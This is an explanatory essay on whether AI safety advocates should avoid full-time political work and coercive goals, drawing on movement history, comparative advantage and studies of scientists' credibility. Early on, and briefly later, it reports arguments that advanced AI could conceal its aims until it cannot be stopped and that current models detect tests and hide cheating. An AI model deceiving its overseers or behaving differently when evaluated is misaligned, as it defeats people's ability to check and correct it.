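# Should AI safety advocates stay out of full-time politics and pursue only uncontroversial, non-coercive goals?

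## The question and how it arose

AI safety advocates try to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence through research, public argument or politics. Some think that technically minded advocates should leave political strategy to others and work only towards goals that few people oppose and that force nobody. Others think that only law can restrain the companies building AI, and that far too few people are trying to get such laws passed.

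### The fear, and the pull towards government

The worry is about superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays launched much of the field, explains it in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). To build a modern AI system, engineers write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system talks like a person, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it does what it does. Controls that work on a weak system may fail on a much stronger one. Engineers can usually learn from a failure and try again, but Yudkowsky thinks they may not get a second chance with superintelligence, because a sufficiently clever system could conceal its aims until nobody can stop it. He adds that the latest models usually detect when someone is testing them, and may try to hide their cheating.

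Many people reject some step of this argument. Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, lists the steps in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), including that superintelligence is possible, that present methods can build it, that it would be all but omnipotent from a human standpoint, and that it would be hostile by default. He rates them from "pretty likely but not proven" down to "very unlikely but not disproven". People who don't share Yudkowsky's confidence can still care about the political question, because a modest chance of catastrophe is enough to raise it.

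The obvious response to the fear is technical safety research, which is scientific work on making AI systems do what people intend (often called alignment) and on detecting when they do not. Some advocates go beyond it for two reasons. The first is competition. Yudkowsky argues that if Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, decided to shut his laboratory, Google would replace him, and that if a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it no longer needed. The second is that partial measures would not bring partial safety. In his view, stopping 5% of AI research would only delay the end slightly, not save 5% of the people. On this reasoning, an effective restraint has to bind every developer in every country, which requires governments.

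Success in technical research may also not be enough. Seehrich and Schmidt point to "gradual disempowerment" in *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance and outreach?*, a post on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this debate takes place. Even obedient AI systems could slowly replace people in firms, courts and ministries until human wishes no longer count for much, and no alignment technique prevents that on its own.

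### From private influence to open contest

The best-known short history of AI safety is *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025) by Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Ngo divides that history into three waves. He covers AI safety together with effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to find the best ways of doing good and that supplied much of the field's money and staff.

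In the first wave, orientation, from about 2005 to 2013, a few people at Oxford and on blogs worked out what there was to worry about. In the second, mobilisation, they began to act on those worries. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy took shape, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and OpenAI and a safety team at DeepMind were founded. The third wave began when what the movement did started to matter to everyone else. Ngo marks it by the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a leading donor, followed by the launch of ChatGPT and then the open letters, summits and government safety institutes.

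During the first two waves, advocates preferred to work privately. They deliberately kept the public out, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), a long report in Transformer, an online publication about AI. They feared that loud talk of superintelligence would start a race to build it. The fear had some basis, since Bostrom's bestseller helped motivate OpenAI's founders.

Quiet influence did not avoid the problem either. Landau-Taylor recounts that DeepMind's first investor met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute, that two of OpenAI's founders had signed an open letter on AI safety months before founding it, and that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on its board. Former OpenAI staff then founded Anthropic as a more careful rival. It raised $580 million. According to *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a post on the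 blog Astral Codex Ten, most of that money came from rationalists and effective altruists whom the safety pitch had convinced. Landau-Taylor concludes that the advocates brought about the race they dreaded. The investments and the board seat are matters of record, but he does not estimate how much later the same systems would have arrived without them.

Both camps now cite this episode. Sceptics of politics see it as a warning that persuading powerful people of AI's importance makes them want it. The political camp blames the privacy of the effort, because a small circle trusted founders and donors and had no power over them afterwards.

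AI safety advocates turned to the public in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs. It followed the letter with a brief for legislators, *Policymaking in the Pause*, whose recommendations included compulsory outside audits, control of access to computing power, national AI agencies and liability for harm. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, went much further, calling for an international ban that governments would enforce, in the last resort by bombing a data centre that violated it. Hundreds of scientists and public figures signed a statement that placed the danger of extinction from AI alongside that of nuclear war. Britain held the first government summit on AI safety that November, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test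 new models.

By 2025 the argument had moved into ordinary politics. *2028 Should Not Be AI Safety's First Foray Into Politics*, a LessWrong post of March that year, urged advocates to test their support in elections well before the next presidential race. That summer the US Senate rejected a proposed moratorium on state AI laws after an outcry from safety advocates and other groups. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy and critic of movement-building, counts child-safety groups, labour unions and populists in the coalition against such federal overrides. He doubts that most of them would ever give up their opposition in exchange for narrow safety rules.

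The industry organised too. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. By spring 2026, Transformer reports, it had disclosed more than $75 million and claimed $140 million. A March protest by the other side in San Francisco drew somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. That side had also gained an ally in Senator Bernie Sanders, who met Yudkowsky in February at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that had by then turned to public communication. On 10 April someone threw a petrol bomb at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Three days later Yudkowsky published his essay on law, in much of which he explains why private violence could not stop AI even if it were permissible.

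### What Ngo takes from the history

Ngo thinks each wave required different habits of mind. In the first, aiming for the largest possible effect worked well. Once people were running companies and handing out money, they also needed firm rules against lying and fraud. The third wave requires what he calls virtue, because politics has few clear ethical lines and a shady actor can do great harm without crossing one. Pursuing rare, huge successes is also dangerous in politics, because a bad law on AI can do damage on the scale of the economy it governs, while a failed start-up merely closes.

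He offers environmentalism as a cautionary tale. He claims that environmentalists helped cause climate change by blocking nuclear power, and that the procedural law they won now obstructs clean energy. He can imagine AI safety advocates doing similar harm by speeding up the race, stalling research on how models work by restricting open models, burdening laboratories with rules that hinder safety techniques, or concentrating control over AI so much that a takeover becomes easier. He also expects advocates to split over central control. Some want it because they fear anarchy, in which anyone can use AI to make a weapon, while others fear concentrated power and want openness. He associates the first group with Democrats and the second with Republicans, and fears that the two will end up fighting each other.

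Ngo calls this history stylised and invites listeners to discount his more provocative claims by about a fifth. His comparison with environmentalism draws mainly on the movement's failures, though he credits it with channelling money into solar power. He also told his audience that he leaned towards the decentralising side and had just argued publicly for a Republican victory, so he is a participant in the dispute he wants to calm. His lesson also gives little practical guidance. Raemon, a LessWrong commenter, replied that being virtuous does not tell anyone what to do.

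Still, Ngo does not recommend withdrawal in his account. He says the field is already involved in politics, whether or not its members like that, and has to get better at politics.

### The argument for staying out

Someone does full-time political strategy if their main job is to win laws, elections or government decisions, rather than to inform the people who make those decisions. A coercive goal is one that advocates reach through legal penalties or force against those who disagree. A non-coercive goal is one they reach through research, information, tools or voluntary agreement. The Future of Life Institute's brief included both a coercive goal, compulsory audits, and a non-coercive one, more money for safety research, which requires nothing of AI companies. An uncontroversial goal is one that no large, organised group opposes at the time, though opponents can organise later.

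The argument then runs:

1. Technically minded people do more good in research and explanation than in politics.
2. Making government policy the main goal provokes opposition, and may produce law that is bad or that officials abuse.
3. Political work damages judgement and honesty, on which the rest of what advocates do depends.
4. Uncontroversial, non-coercive means can achieve enough.

So technically minded advocates should stay out of full-time political strategy and pursue only uncontroversial, non-coercive goals.

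This is a composite. Its parts come from writers who disagree with one another, and none of them signs up to the whole.

The first premise is about comparative advantage, which means that the right person for a task is whoever gives up the least other valuable work to do it. This premise has circulated mostly as career advice. *Even More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* argued that technical safety researchers were scarce, estimating that only 100 to 200 people did the work full-time. Its author later added a note that policy had come to seem more tractable and alignment research less so. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo resists that sort of pessimism about research because people have so often underestimated how fast scientific knowledge grows. He had also defended policy careers against a sceptic called Ben in *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy*.

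Premise 2 has the most defenders, and they fear different things. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo uses "structural power-seeking" to mean acting in ways that greatly increase one's power, whatever the motive. Other people react to the power and discount the motive, which is reasonable when so many arguments are excuses for seizing power. He counts the rise of a movement for open-source, accelerated AI among the reactions that safety advocates have already provoked. Such reactions can lead to politicisation, in which supporting or opposing an issue becomes part of a party's identity. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, expects a mass movement to drift towards jobs, inequality and dislike of technology companies, and to discredit the experts associated with it. Landau-Taylor predicts that if advocates convince Washington that AI decides the future, the government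 will build it for the military.

The damage described in the third premise comes from habit. Ngo observes that reputational fights accumulate into an "us vs them" mentality, which makes it harder to find out what is true. A commenter on Seehrich and Schmidt's post said more harshly that politics demands some deception, or at least silence about inconvenient evidence. Advocates are tempted to replace a candid message, which fully states what they believe about the risk and the remedy, with a softened one, which is true but weaker or framed differently so that more people will accept it. Another commenter denied that effective politics needs deception and thought that deception tends to backfire.

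The fourth premise has the least support. Some writers suggest what non-coercive work might look like. Ngo favours informing the public and building legitimacy and competence. Landau-Taylor wants worried people to improve universities, companies and government departments generally. In a reply to *Nonpartisan AI safety*, a commenter proposes training AI systems to give wise advice, which would be worth having whether AI turns out benign or dangerous. None of them shows that such measures would be enough, as the conclusion requires. The first three premises concern the drawbacks of political work, and only the fourth implies that the world can do without it. Without the fourth premise, the argument supports, at most, a division of labour in which somebody else goes into politics.

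### The case for politics

Opponents begin by denying that fourth premise. They argue that voluntary measures leave the least careful developer free to continue, so the remedy has to be international law. Yudkowsky wants the specialised chips that train and run large AI systems confined to a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He concedes that this is "an invocation of force", though of a kind that people can predict and avoid by obeying the law.

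Kuperman (2026), in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, is much less sure than Yudkowsky that AI would kill everyone, but asks how anyone expects such a demanding law to pass without a political movement behind it. He argues that public support alone is not enough. Most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, yet federal law still forbids it, and asbestos was a known carcinogen for decades before the Environmental Protection Agency banned its most common form in 2024. He also argues that safety advocates cannot keep AI out of politics by abstaining, because the AI lobby will spend money whether or not they take part. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First similarly told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI either way, for whichever constituencies organise.

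### Accepting part of the argument

Most people in the dispute accept only some of the premises. Leicht accepts much of premise 2 and objects to a broad popular movement, but he still wants expert advocacy and narrow groups that speak for particular constituencies, such as artists or young people. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* states that "AI safety *is* politics", since nobody can ask governments to regulate chips or sign treaties and stay out of politics, but it advises staying out of every other political dispute. *Pragmatisation*, a reply to another of Ngo's essays, grants that good intellectual norms matter but says they are likely to achieve little without a realistic approach to money and power.

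The two halves of the conclusion are also independent. A lobbyist who spends her career asking for research grants works full-time in politics for a non-coercive goal. A mathematician who signs one letter calling for a treaty supports a coercive goal without working full-time in politics.

People who avoid full-time political strategy can still advise governments. *You're an AI Expert, Not an Influencer* describes the professional's role as warning about the risk, answering questions and presenting solutions, and a researcher can do all of that before a parliamentary committee and return to work the next day. It is also possible to go further without trying to change what politicians want. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* describes the option of taking politicians' present level of interest as fixed and designing proposals that reduce AI risk while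 genuinely serving another aim they already have. Writing those proposals will be a full-time job for some people.

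## Which roles suit technically minded people

People have to write those proposals and sell them to politicians. According to premise 1, technically minded people should rarely do either, because they do more good in research and explanation. Whether they are good at politics is not quite the right test of this premise, because a scientist can be better at politics than everyone around her and still do more good in the laboratory.

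### Ana and Ben

Take two invented people, each of whom can spend a year on research or on advocacy.

| | Research per year | Advocacy per year | Research given up per unit of advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 1.67 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |

Ana is better than Ben at both research and advocacy, but she gives up 1.67 units of research for each unit of advocacy, while he gives up only 0.4. If one of them is to advocate, it should be Ben. The pair will then produce 10 units of research and 5 of advocacy. If they swapped roles, they would produce 2 units of research and 6 of advocacy, gaining one unit of advocacy but losing eight of research.

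Whether Ana should join Ben in advocacy depends on *v*, the value of a unit of advocacy measured in units of research. If *v* is below 0.4, both should do research. If it is between 0.4 and 1.67, Ben should advocate and Ana should do research. If it is above 1.67, both should advocate, even though Ana is five times as productive as Ben at research.

For people like Ana, premise 1 means that *v* is below 1.67, or whatever the figure is for real people. The hundredth person on a task usually adds less than the third, so *v* falls as more people become advocates and rises as more become researchers. People who agree about Ana's talents can therefore still disagree about her career if they disagree about which kind of work is scarcer.

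The example leaves out several complications. People can learn, so Ana's 6 might become a 9 after two years in Washington. There are also many kinds of advocacy, and an hour of testimony from the person who designed a safety test can't replace an hour at a fundraising dinner, or the reverse. And *v* could be negative if political work provokes enough opposition or does enough damage to the thinking of those who do it, in which case even Ben should go back to research.

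### Counting researchers and advocates

The most explicit claim that advocates are scarce came in 2025 from the Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws and was running out of money. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, used the websites of relevant American organisations and some LinkedIn profiles to sort their staff by job title. He counted a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate, and divided managers and support staff between the two. This gave 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 to one. He estimates that the ratio would still be nearly three to one if every researcher spent a tenth of her time on advocacy and was half as effective at it as a professional.

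He excluded government employees, most professors, his own ten staff and groups based in Britain. He did not publish the list but offered to show it to people with specific concerns, so an outsider who doubts his sorting has to ask him or repeat the work. He was also appealing for donations to an advocacy group at the time. However, some of his choices weaken his own case, such as leaving out all 22 staff of Epoch AI, a research group he could have counted on the researchers' side.

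A larger problem with using the count against premise 1 is that Green-Lowe counted people who study AI policy and excluded technical safety researchers. When a reader raised this, he replied that he had no complaints about technical research. He thinks good alignment techniques spread without much help because AI companies want systems that follow instructions, while good policy ideas need more help because somebody powerful usually stands to lose by them. Policy analysts can reasonably take his ratio as a reason to consider lobbying, but it doesn't directly apply to scientists who study the insides of neural networks.

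His argument for changing the ratio depends on the difference between central and supporting work. One surveyor is a great help to a thousand builders but very little help to two, and he regards policy researchers as the surveyors. He also expresses the value of the field's policy work as *Q* × *P*, the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy. If *Q* and *P* each grow in proportion to the number of people working on them, the product is largest when the field's roughly 258 people are divided equally, and it is then about 48% larger than under the split he found. That would justify moving about 73 people into advocacy, but not his further claim that advocates should outnumber researchers. That claim also requires his assumption that good ideas have already piled up unused, so another researcher adds little to *Q*.

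The sum also treats every researcher as an equally good advocate, which Green-Lowe himself doesn't believe. He writes that the best advocates are typically extroverts who enjoy keeping up with strangers and can quickly work out what those strangers feel, and he thinks these traits are uncommon among people who chose long hours of solitary reading. His account of the job suggests why the traits matter. A congressional aide who works 3,000 hours a year might cover six areas of policy, with 20 topics in each and 25 proposals on each topic, which leaves one hour a year per proposal. To get that hour, an advocate holds happy hours, prints two-page handouts and keeps going back to Capitol Hill. Knowing how a neural network learns may be a great help once the meeting starts, but it does little to secure one. His account comes close to conceding premise 1, yet he still wants as many policy researchers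 as possible to switch, so in terms of the example he must think *v* is very high.

The figures for technical research are rougher. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 70 technical and 49 non-technical organisations and estimates that they employ about 600 and 500 full-time staff respectively. The author's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. By these estimates, non-technical work has been catching up fast, although some of the rise comes from including organisations that the earlier count missed. For each organisation, the author checked team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. One reader noticed that he kept revising his figures for past years upwards, and calculated that he was probably still undercounting by 50 to 100%. His "non-technical" category also combines lobbyists with policy scholars, so it doesn't show how scarce lobbyists are.

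Other evidence comes from recruitment. Topaz, agucova and Bates, in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (2026), expected more than 20 research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year, about twice the whole field's staff in the 2025 count. They found only about seven programmes for all other kinds of work combined, with around 300 fellows in total. They report that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract five or fewer. They spoke to about 30 senior people and announced a training programme for generalists in the same post.

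*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of hiring evidence from spring 2026, reports that the field has plenty of junior researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them, so organisations hire only juniors who can already work alone. In policy, the review found signs of demand for people who combine technical and political knowledge, and for experienced political operators. Those signs come partly from unpublished data, and the author is least sure about policy.

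If the review is right, premise 1 is strongest for senior researchers, whom the field can't easily replace. It is much weaker for a recent fellow who has been turned down for ten research posts, because she gives up very little research by doing other work. That work need not be political. The generalists Topaz and colleagues want are programme managers, founders and chiefs of staff, and someone can run a research fellowship for years without dealing with legislators.

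### Buying time

Others have argued that even some employed researchers should change roles. In 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez recommended in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* that 40 to 60% of alignment researchers work on delaying dangerous AI. They thought about 20% already were.

Their main argument is that an ordinary researcher who delays superintelligence gives the few best researchers more time, which may be worth more than anything she would have discovered herself. They find it plausible that each of the best alignment researchers is worth more than 50 or 100 median ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the field has 300 researchers, three of whom are each worth 100 of the rest. Together they produce as much in a year as 597 ordinary researchers would, so the field loses 1/597 of its yearly output when one ordinary researcher leaves. She makes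 up for that loss if she delays superintelligence by 1/597 of a year, or about fifteen hours.

A commenter called Linch argued that if perhaps 300 people work on alignment and 30,000 on making AI more capable, then on a naive view buying time is 100 times less efficient than alignment research, so anyone who chooses it should be 100 times better at it than at research. On those figures, delaying AI by even fifteen hours means cancelling a year's work by about fifty of the 30,000 people.

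How hard it is to make up for the lost research depends on the method. Few researchers could persuade fifty engineers a year to quit their jobs. But a researcher whose safety test led every major laboratory to hold back for a week would make up for the loss of her own research about eleven times over. If her efforts instead sped up the race by fifteen hours, they would double the loss, and the history of OpenAI's founding suggests that warnings about AI can speed it up.

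Larsen and colleagues admit that many of their suggestions carry serious risks. Larsen thought the strongest objection was that slowing the more careful laboratories might let a less careful one get ahead. One critic replied that about half of the suggestions do harm if done badly, and that the best way to carry out the rest is to join a safety or governance team inside an AI company.

Very little of the proposal is politics in the ordinary sense. The three wrote mainly about conferences for researchers from rival laboratories, tests that show when a model has become dangerous, and experiments that demonstrate theoretical worries in practice, all of which are non-coercive. They said they had little experience of work involving governments. They also thought that time-buying called for somewhat different abilities from alignment research: strengthening other people's ideas, designing experiments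 and explaining things well, rather than tolerating months of confusion about an abstract problem. A researcher with the first set of abilities but not the second could follow their advice without contacting legislators.

### Roles between research and campaigning

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles a scientist can take in public life, only one of which is campaigning.

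A *pure scientist* publishes findings and lets others decide how to use them, as a mathematician working on the theory of neural networks may. A *science arbiter* answers factual questions that decision-makers ask. Technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute do this when they test whether a new model can carry out a cyberattack. An *issue advocate* tries to narrow the choice to one option, as Yudkowsky does when he calls for a treaty. An *honest broker of policy alternatives* sets out a range of options and their likely effects, and lets somebody else choose. An analyst does this when comparing licensing, liability and compulsory audits for a minister without picking one.

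An expert witness can play three of these roles in one afternoon. She is an arbiter when she tells a senator whether developers can detect a model that hides its aims, a broker when she explains what Congress could do about it, and an advocate when she names the bill she would vote for.

Pielke thinks the right role for a scientist depends on the dispute. If a tornado may be heading for a town, everyone wants to survive and the facts will more or less settle what to do, so the town needs an arbiter. When people want different things, more facts won't settle the matter, and a scientist who gets involved has to choose between advocating and brokering. He warns against disguised advocacy, in which a scientist presents a political preference as though it followed from the evidence. AI raises both sorts of question. Whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen is a question like the tornado,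 but how much prosperity to give up for a given reduction in the risk of extinction depends on what people want.

Of the four, only the issue advocate can be a full-time political strategist in the sense used here. A government tester may work for the state all her life, and her findings may lead a minister to block a product, without her ever trying to win anything. Ben could replace Ana in the example with fairly little loss, but he couldn't replace the tester, because he can't run a test he doesn't understand. A technically minded person who wants to affect government can probably do the most good in jobs of this kind, where her knowledge is indispensable and she isn't expected to be charming. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that some government posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law or policy degree, and many require a move to Washington or Brussels.

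Max Winga, a physicist who left technical safety research for the campaign group ControlAI, advised other experts in early 2026 on how to appear in public. He argues that people follow influencers for who they are and professionals for what they know, and that an AI expert is a professional. He imagines an expert who posts an angry opinion about a political scandal over alpine worms. The expert annoys the part of his audience that likes the worms, gives the AI industry a quotation to use against him, and links AI risk with the anti-worm party, all without changing anyone's mind about worms. In Winga's view, the expert should have said that the subject was outside his expertise, or said nothing.

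Winga's real example is Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work helped create modern AI. In a public conversation with Bernie Sanders, Hinton used the storming of the US Capitol to illustrate the power of persuasion. Sanders paused and changed the subject, though he may well have shared Hinton's opinion of the event. When a political controversy does bear on AI, Winga recommends describing the main positions fairly before explaining how the risk affects them.

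This advice leaves room for political work. Winga wants an international ban on superintelligence, and he told a commenter that it would be better if nearly everyone in technical safety research stopped and warned the world instead. But he would like them to express only one political opinion in public. Some readers doubted that this would work. One thought that audiences guess a speaker's politics however careful the speaker is, and another thought that supposedly neutral experts have little influence now anyway. A reader also described the advice as closer to folk wisdom than to something backed by evidence. There is some evidence from other sciences, however.

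### What advocacy costs a scientist

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a post from his Facebook page. The versions ranged from plain information to support for a particular policy. A member of the team describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* According to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*, five of the six versions did no harm to Wilson's credibility or to that of his colleagues.

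The exception was a post in favour of building more nuclear power plants. Wilson's credibility did not suffer when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, although such limits are just as specific and a government would have to impose them on unwilling companies. So the public did not seem to object to coercion itself. *Advocacy* (2025), a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, similarly interprets the evidence as showing that supporting widely accepted measures does a scientist little harm, but supporting certain others may do some. In *Controversy matters* (2017), Beall, Myers and colleagues compared scientists who gave only information with those who also backed an uncontroversial or a controversial solution. Advocacy raised credibility on some issues and lowered it on one.

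Endorsing a candidate, however, can reduce trust in a scientific institution. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer, Zhang randomly assigned 4,260 Americans to read about either the endorsement or the journal's new visual design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023). Among supporters of Donald Trump, reading about the endorsement caused a large fall in trust in *Nature*, and they requested far fewer of its articles about vaccines when Zhang offered them. Their trust in scientists generally also fell, but by considerably less, as Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin note in their *Reproduction* of the study. Biden's supporters hardly changed their opinion of the journal, and there was little sign that anyone changed their opinion of the candidates.

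Individual scientists also seem to lose credibility when they express partisan views. In another online experiment, 3,700 Americans and 135 journalists rated invented academics whose social media posts were neutral or leaned left or right to different degrees. They found the neutral academics most credible and trusted the others less the more partisan their posts were. Trust fell most among readers on the opposing side.

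Protest falls between supporting a policy and supporting a party. A survey taken just before and after the 2017 March for Science found that liberals thought better of scientists afterwards and conservatives thought worse of them. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) gave 2,856 Americans short descriptions of a protest against oil and gas drilling. In some, an environmental scientist endorsed the protest, in others the scientist took part, and the control mentioned no scientist. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, a scientist's endorsement or participation did not increase opposition to drilling.

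Taking part in the protest did not make the scientist less credible than endorsing it. But *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (2026) notes that no version of the experiment featured a scientist who did neither. The experiment therefore can't show whether either kind of activism reduces credibility compared with keeping quiet.

These results support Winga's view fairly well. Scientists usually lose little credibility by recommending a policy within their own subject, but they lose a good deal by taking sides between parties. None of the experiments involved AI, though. People might react to a call for compulsory safety tests as they did to a call for emission limits, and to a call for an international ban as they did to a call for nuclear power plants, or possibly worse. Most of the experiments also measured reactions to one brief message, which is a poor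 guide to the effects of ten years of campaigning. The climate scientist Simon Donner, quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), welcomed the finding about Dr Wilson but warned scientists not to treat it as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

The experiments also didn't measure opinion among scientists, only among the public and, in one case, journalists. *Advocacy* distinguishes a scientist's credibility with the public from her credibility with other scientists, who may begin to doubt that she can still be objective. If Ana hopes to return to research after two years of lobbying, she needs to know what her colleagues will think.

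### Politics for an hour

Ana could also stay in her job and do a little politics. Working researchers did so in July 2026, when they signed a public letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and hundreds of scientists signed the extinction statement in 2023.

Comparative advantage looks quite different for a few hours of politics than for a full-time political job. If Ana works 2,000 hours a year and produces 10 units of research, spending an hour reading and signing a letter reduces her output by 0.005 units. Her signature also carries more weight while she remains a researcher, because a legislator can see that someone who builds or tests these systems is worried about them, whereas he would expect a lobbyist to want a law. Her first few hours of politics in a year may therefore be far more valuable than the thousandth, and they take the least away from her research. The experiments on credibility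 also offer some reassurance that signing won't damage hers, provided the letter is about AI and doesn't mention parties or candidates.

Green-Lowe argues that ten researchers who each give a tenth of their time to politics achieve no more than one full-time advocate, and probably less, because they never get enough practice. A professional repeats the same pitch until she knows which version works, and she has an office near Congress and a paid database of staff contacts. A visiting researcher has to travel there and work through jet lag. He suggests that researchers who believe they influence policy ask themselves which officials they have spoken to in the past month and what those officials promised to do.

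That is a fair test of private meetings, where skill and persistence matter. It is less fair for signatures and testimony, whose influence depends on who gives them. But signatures and testimony still depend on people who do the work full-time. A researcher may spend only an hour on a letter, but others have to draft it, negotiate the wording, collect several hundred signatures and then take it to legislators who have one hour a year for the subject.

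## Coercive and non-coercive goals

Researchers may sign letters asking legislators for a research grant or for an international ban. According to premise 4, advocates can achieve enough by asking only for things like the grant, which force nobody and which no large group opposes. To test that premise, we need to know what counts as force. This is hard to settle because governments pay for even research grants with taxes, which are compulsory.

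### What coercion is

Most modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose that a government forbids companies to train very large AI models without a licence, on pain of a heavy fine, and that an invented company, Aster, drops its plan to train one. In the simplified version of Nozick's definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives, the government has coerced Aster if:

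1. the government aims to stop Aster from training the model;
2. it communicates a claim to Aster;
3. the claim is that, if Aster trains the model, the government will do something that makes training it less attractive than not training it;
4. Aster finds the claim credible;
5. Aster does not train the model;
6. part of Aster's reason is to avoid what the government threatened.

Under the last two conditions, if Aster trains the model anyway and pays the fine, the government has only tried to coerce it. If Aster never wanted the model, the government hasn't coerced it either. These conditions may make sense for deciding whether to blame Aster for something it did under pressure, but they don't help us sort proposals before anyone has responded to them. Some philosophers therefore call the technique coercive whether or not it works, which is the more useful sense here.

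Nozick also leaves out direct force. Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes physical coercion, such as imprisonment, from volitional coercion, which usually works through threats and leaves the victim a choice of sorts. Fining the owner of a data centre is volitional coercion, while sending the police to unplug the machines is much closer to physical coercion.

A threat, which would leave someone worse off than some baseline, also has to be distinguished from an offer, which would not. The baseline is usually obvious, but suppose a government announces that it will buy AI only from companies that admit outside auditors. This is an offer to a company that has never sold to the government, but a company that depends on government contracts will probably call it a threat, because it expected the contracts to continue.

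Alan Wertheimer, who wrote the standard book on coercion, uses a moral baseline. On his account, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than he ought to be, and it coerces him only if he has no reasonable choice but to give in. This fits many ordinary judgements, such as that an employer coerces an employee by saying "Sleep with me or I will fire you" but not by saying "Do your job or I will fire you."

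Wertheimer's definition is much less useful in a dispute about AI. The legal philosopher William Edmundson has pointed out that if the state is entitled to punish an act, then punishing it leaves the offender no worse off than he ought to be, so on this kind of account a just law doesn't coerce. Someone who thinks that nobody has a right to gamble with everyone's lives could then call a worldwide ban on superintelligence non-coercive, while someone who thinks that companies may build what they like would call it coercive. The definition can't settle the matter, because they disagree about what companies are entitled to do. It is better to keep legal penalties and force as the test of coercion, and to ask separately whether they are justified.

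Edmundson observes in *Is Law Coercive?* that people regard anything coercive as suspect until someone defends it, so calling an opponent's proposal coercive gives a rhetorical advantage. Calling a licensing law coercive is a fair reason to ask for its justification, but not to assume it has none.

A statute that founds an AI safety institute doesn't threaten anyone with a sanction. H. L. A. Hart, whom Jotwell quotes on this point, thought it plainly wrong that every law must have a sanction, but plausible that a legal system must have sanctions for some of its rules. People sometimes say that all law is coercive, which is true in the sense that every statute belongs to a system that uses force against people who defy it, if only to collect the taxes that pay for the institute. For choosing between proposals, asking who would face sanctions under each one, and what those sanctions would be,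 is more useful.

### From research papers to treaties

The goals of AI safety advocates can be put in rough order of how little choice they leave to a developer.

| Goal | Example | What happens to a developer that won't cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | A paper on detecting models that hide their aims | Nothing |
| Free safety tools | Software that finds security flaws | It does without the tool |
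| Voluntary standards | A public promise to hire outside auditors | Critics and customers may complain |
| Mandatory disclosure | A duty to publish safety plans, as in some state laws | It pays a fine, but may build what it likes |
| Liability | A duty to pay for harm that a model causes | Courts may make it pay, if harm occurs |
| Licensing | Official permission before training or release | It can't lawfully go ahead |
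| Moratorium | A ban on training models above a certain size | It can't lawfully go ahead, however careful it is |
| Enforced treaty | Yudkowsky's supervised data centres | Governments may use force, even in countries that didn't sign |

Which policies are more coercive depends on the details. Liability rules don't forbid anything, but a company that might owe billions of dollars may well drop a project. A harsh liability rule can therefore restrain developers more than a licence that officials grant to every applicant.

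Tax-funded safety research is harder to classify as coercive or non-coercive. If Congress spent $300 million a year on it, it would cost each American taxpayer about $2, and payment would be compulsory. But the programme would not require developers to do anything. If tax funding alone made a goal coercive, almost everything that governments do would count as coercive, including Landau-Taylor's suggestion of improving government departments.

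Whistleblower protection seems to give employees a freedom, but some forms of it also coerce employers. Suppose a company makes its engineers sign agreements never to criticise it. A law that stops courts from enforcing those agreements reduces coercion, because the engineers no longer have to fear a lawsuit. A law that fines the company for sacking a whistleblower does coerce the company, although it loses only a way of punishing people who report dangers.

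Pledges made under threat of law are the hardest to classify. The 2023 open letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if laboratories didn't pause voluntarily. In September 2026, six large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls and audits. The accord is voluntary, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making it legally binding.

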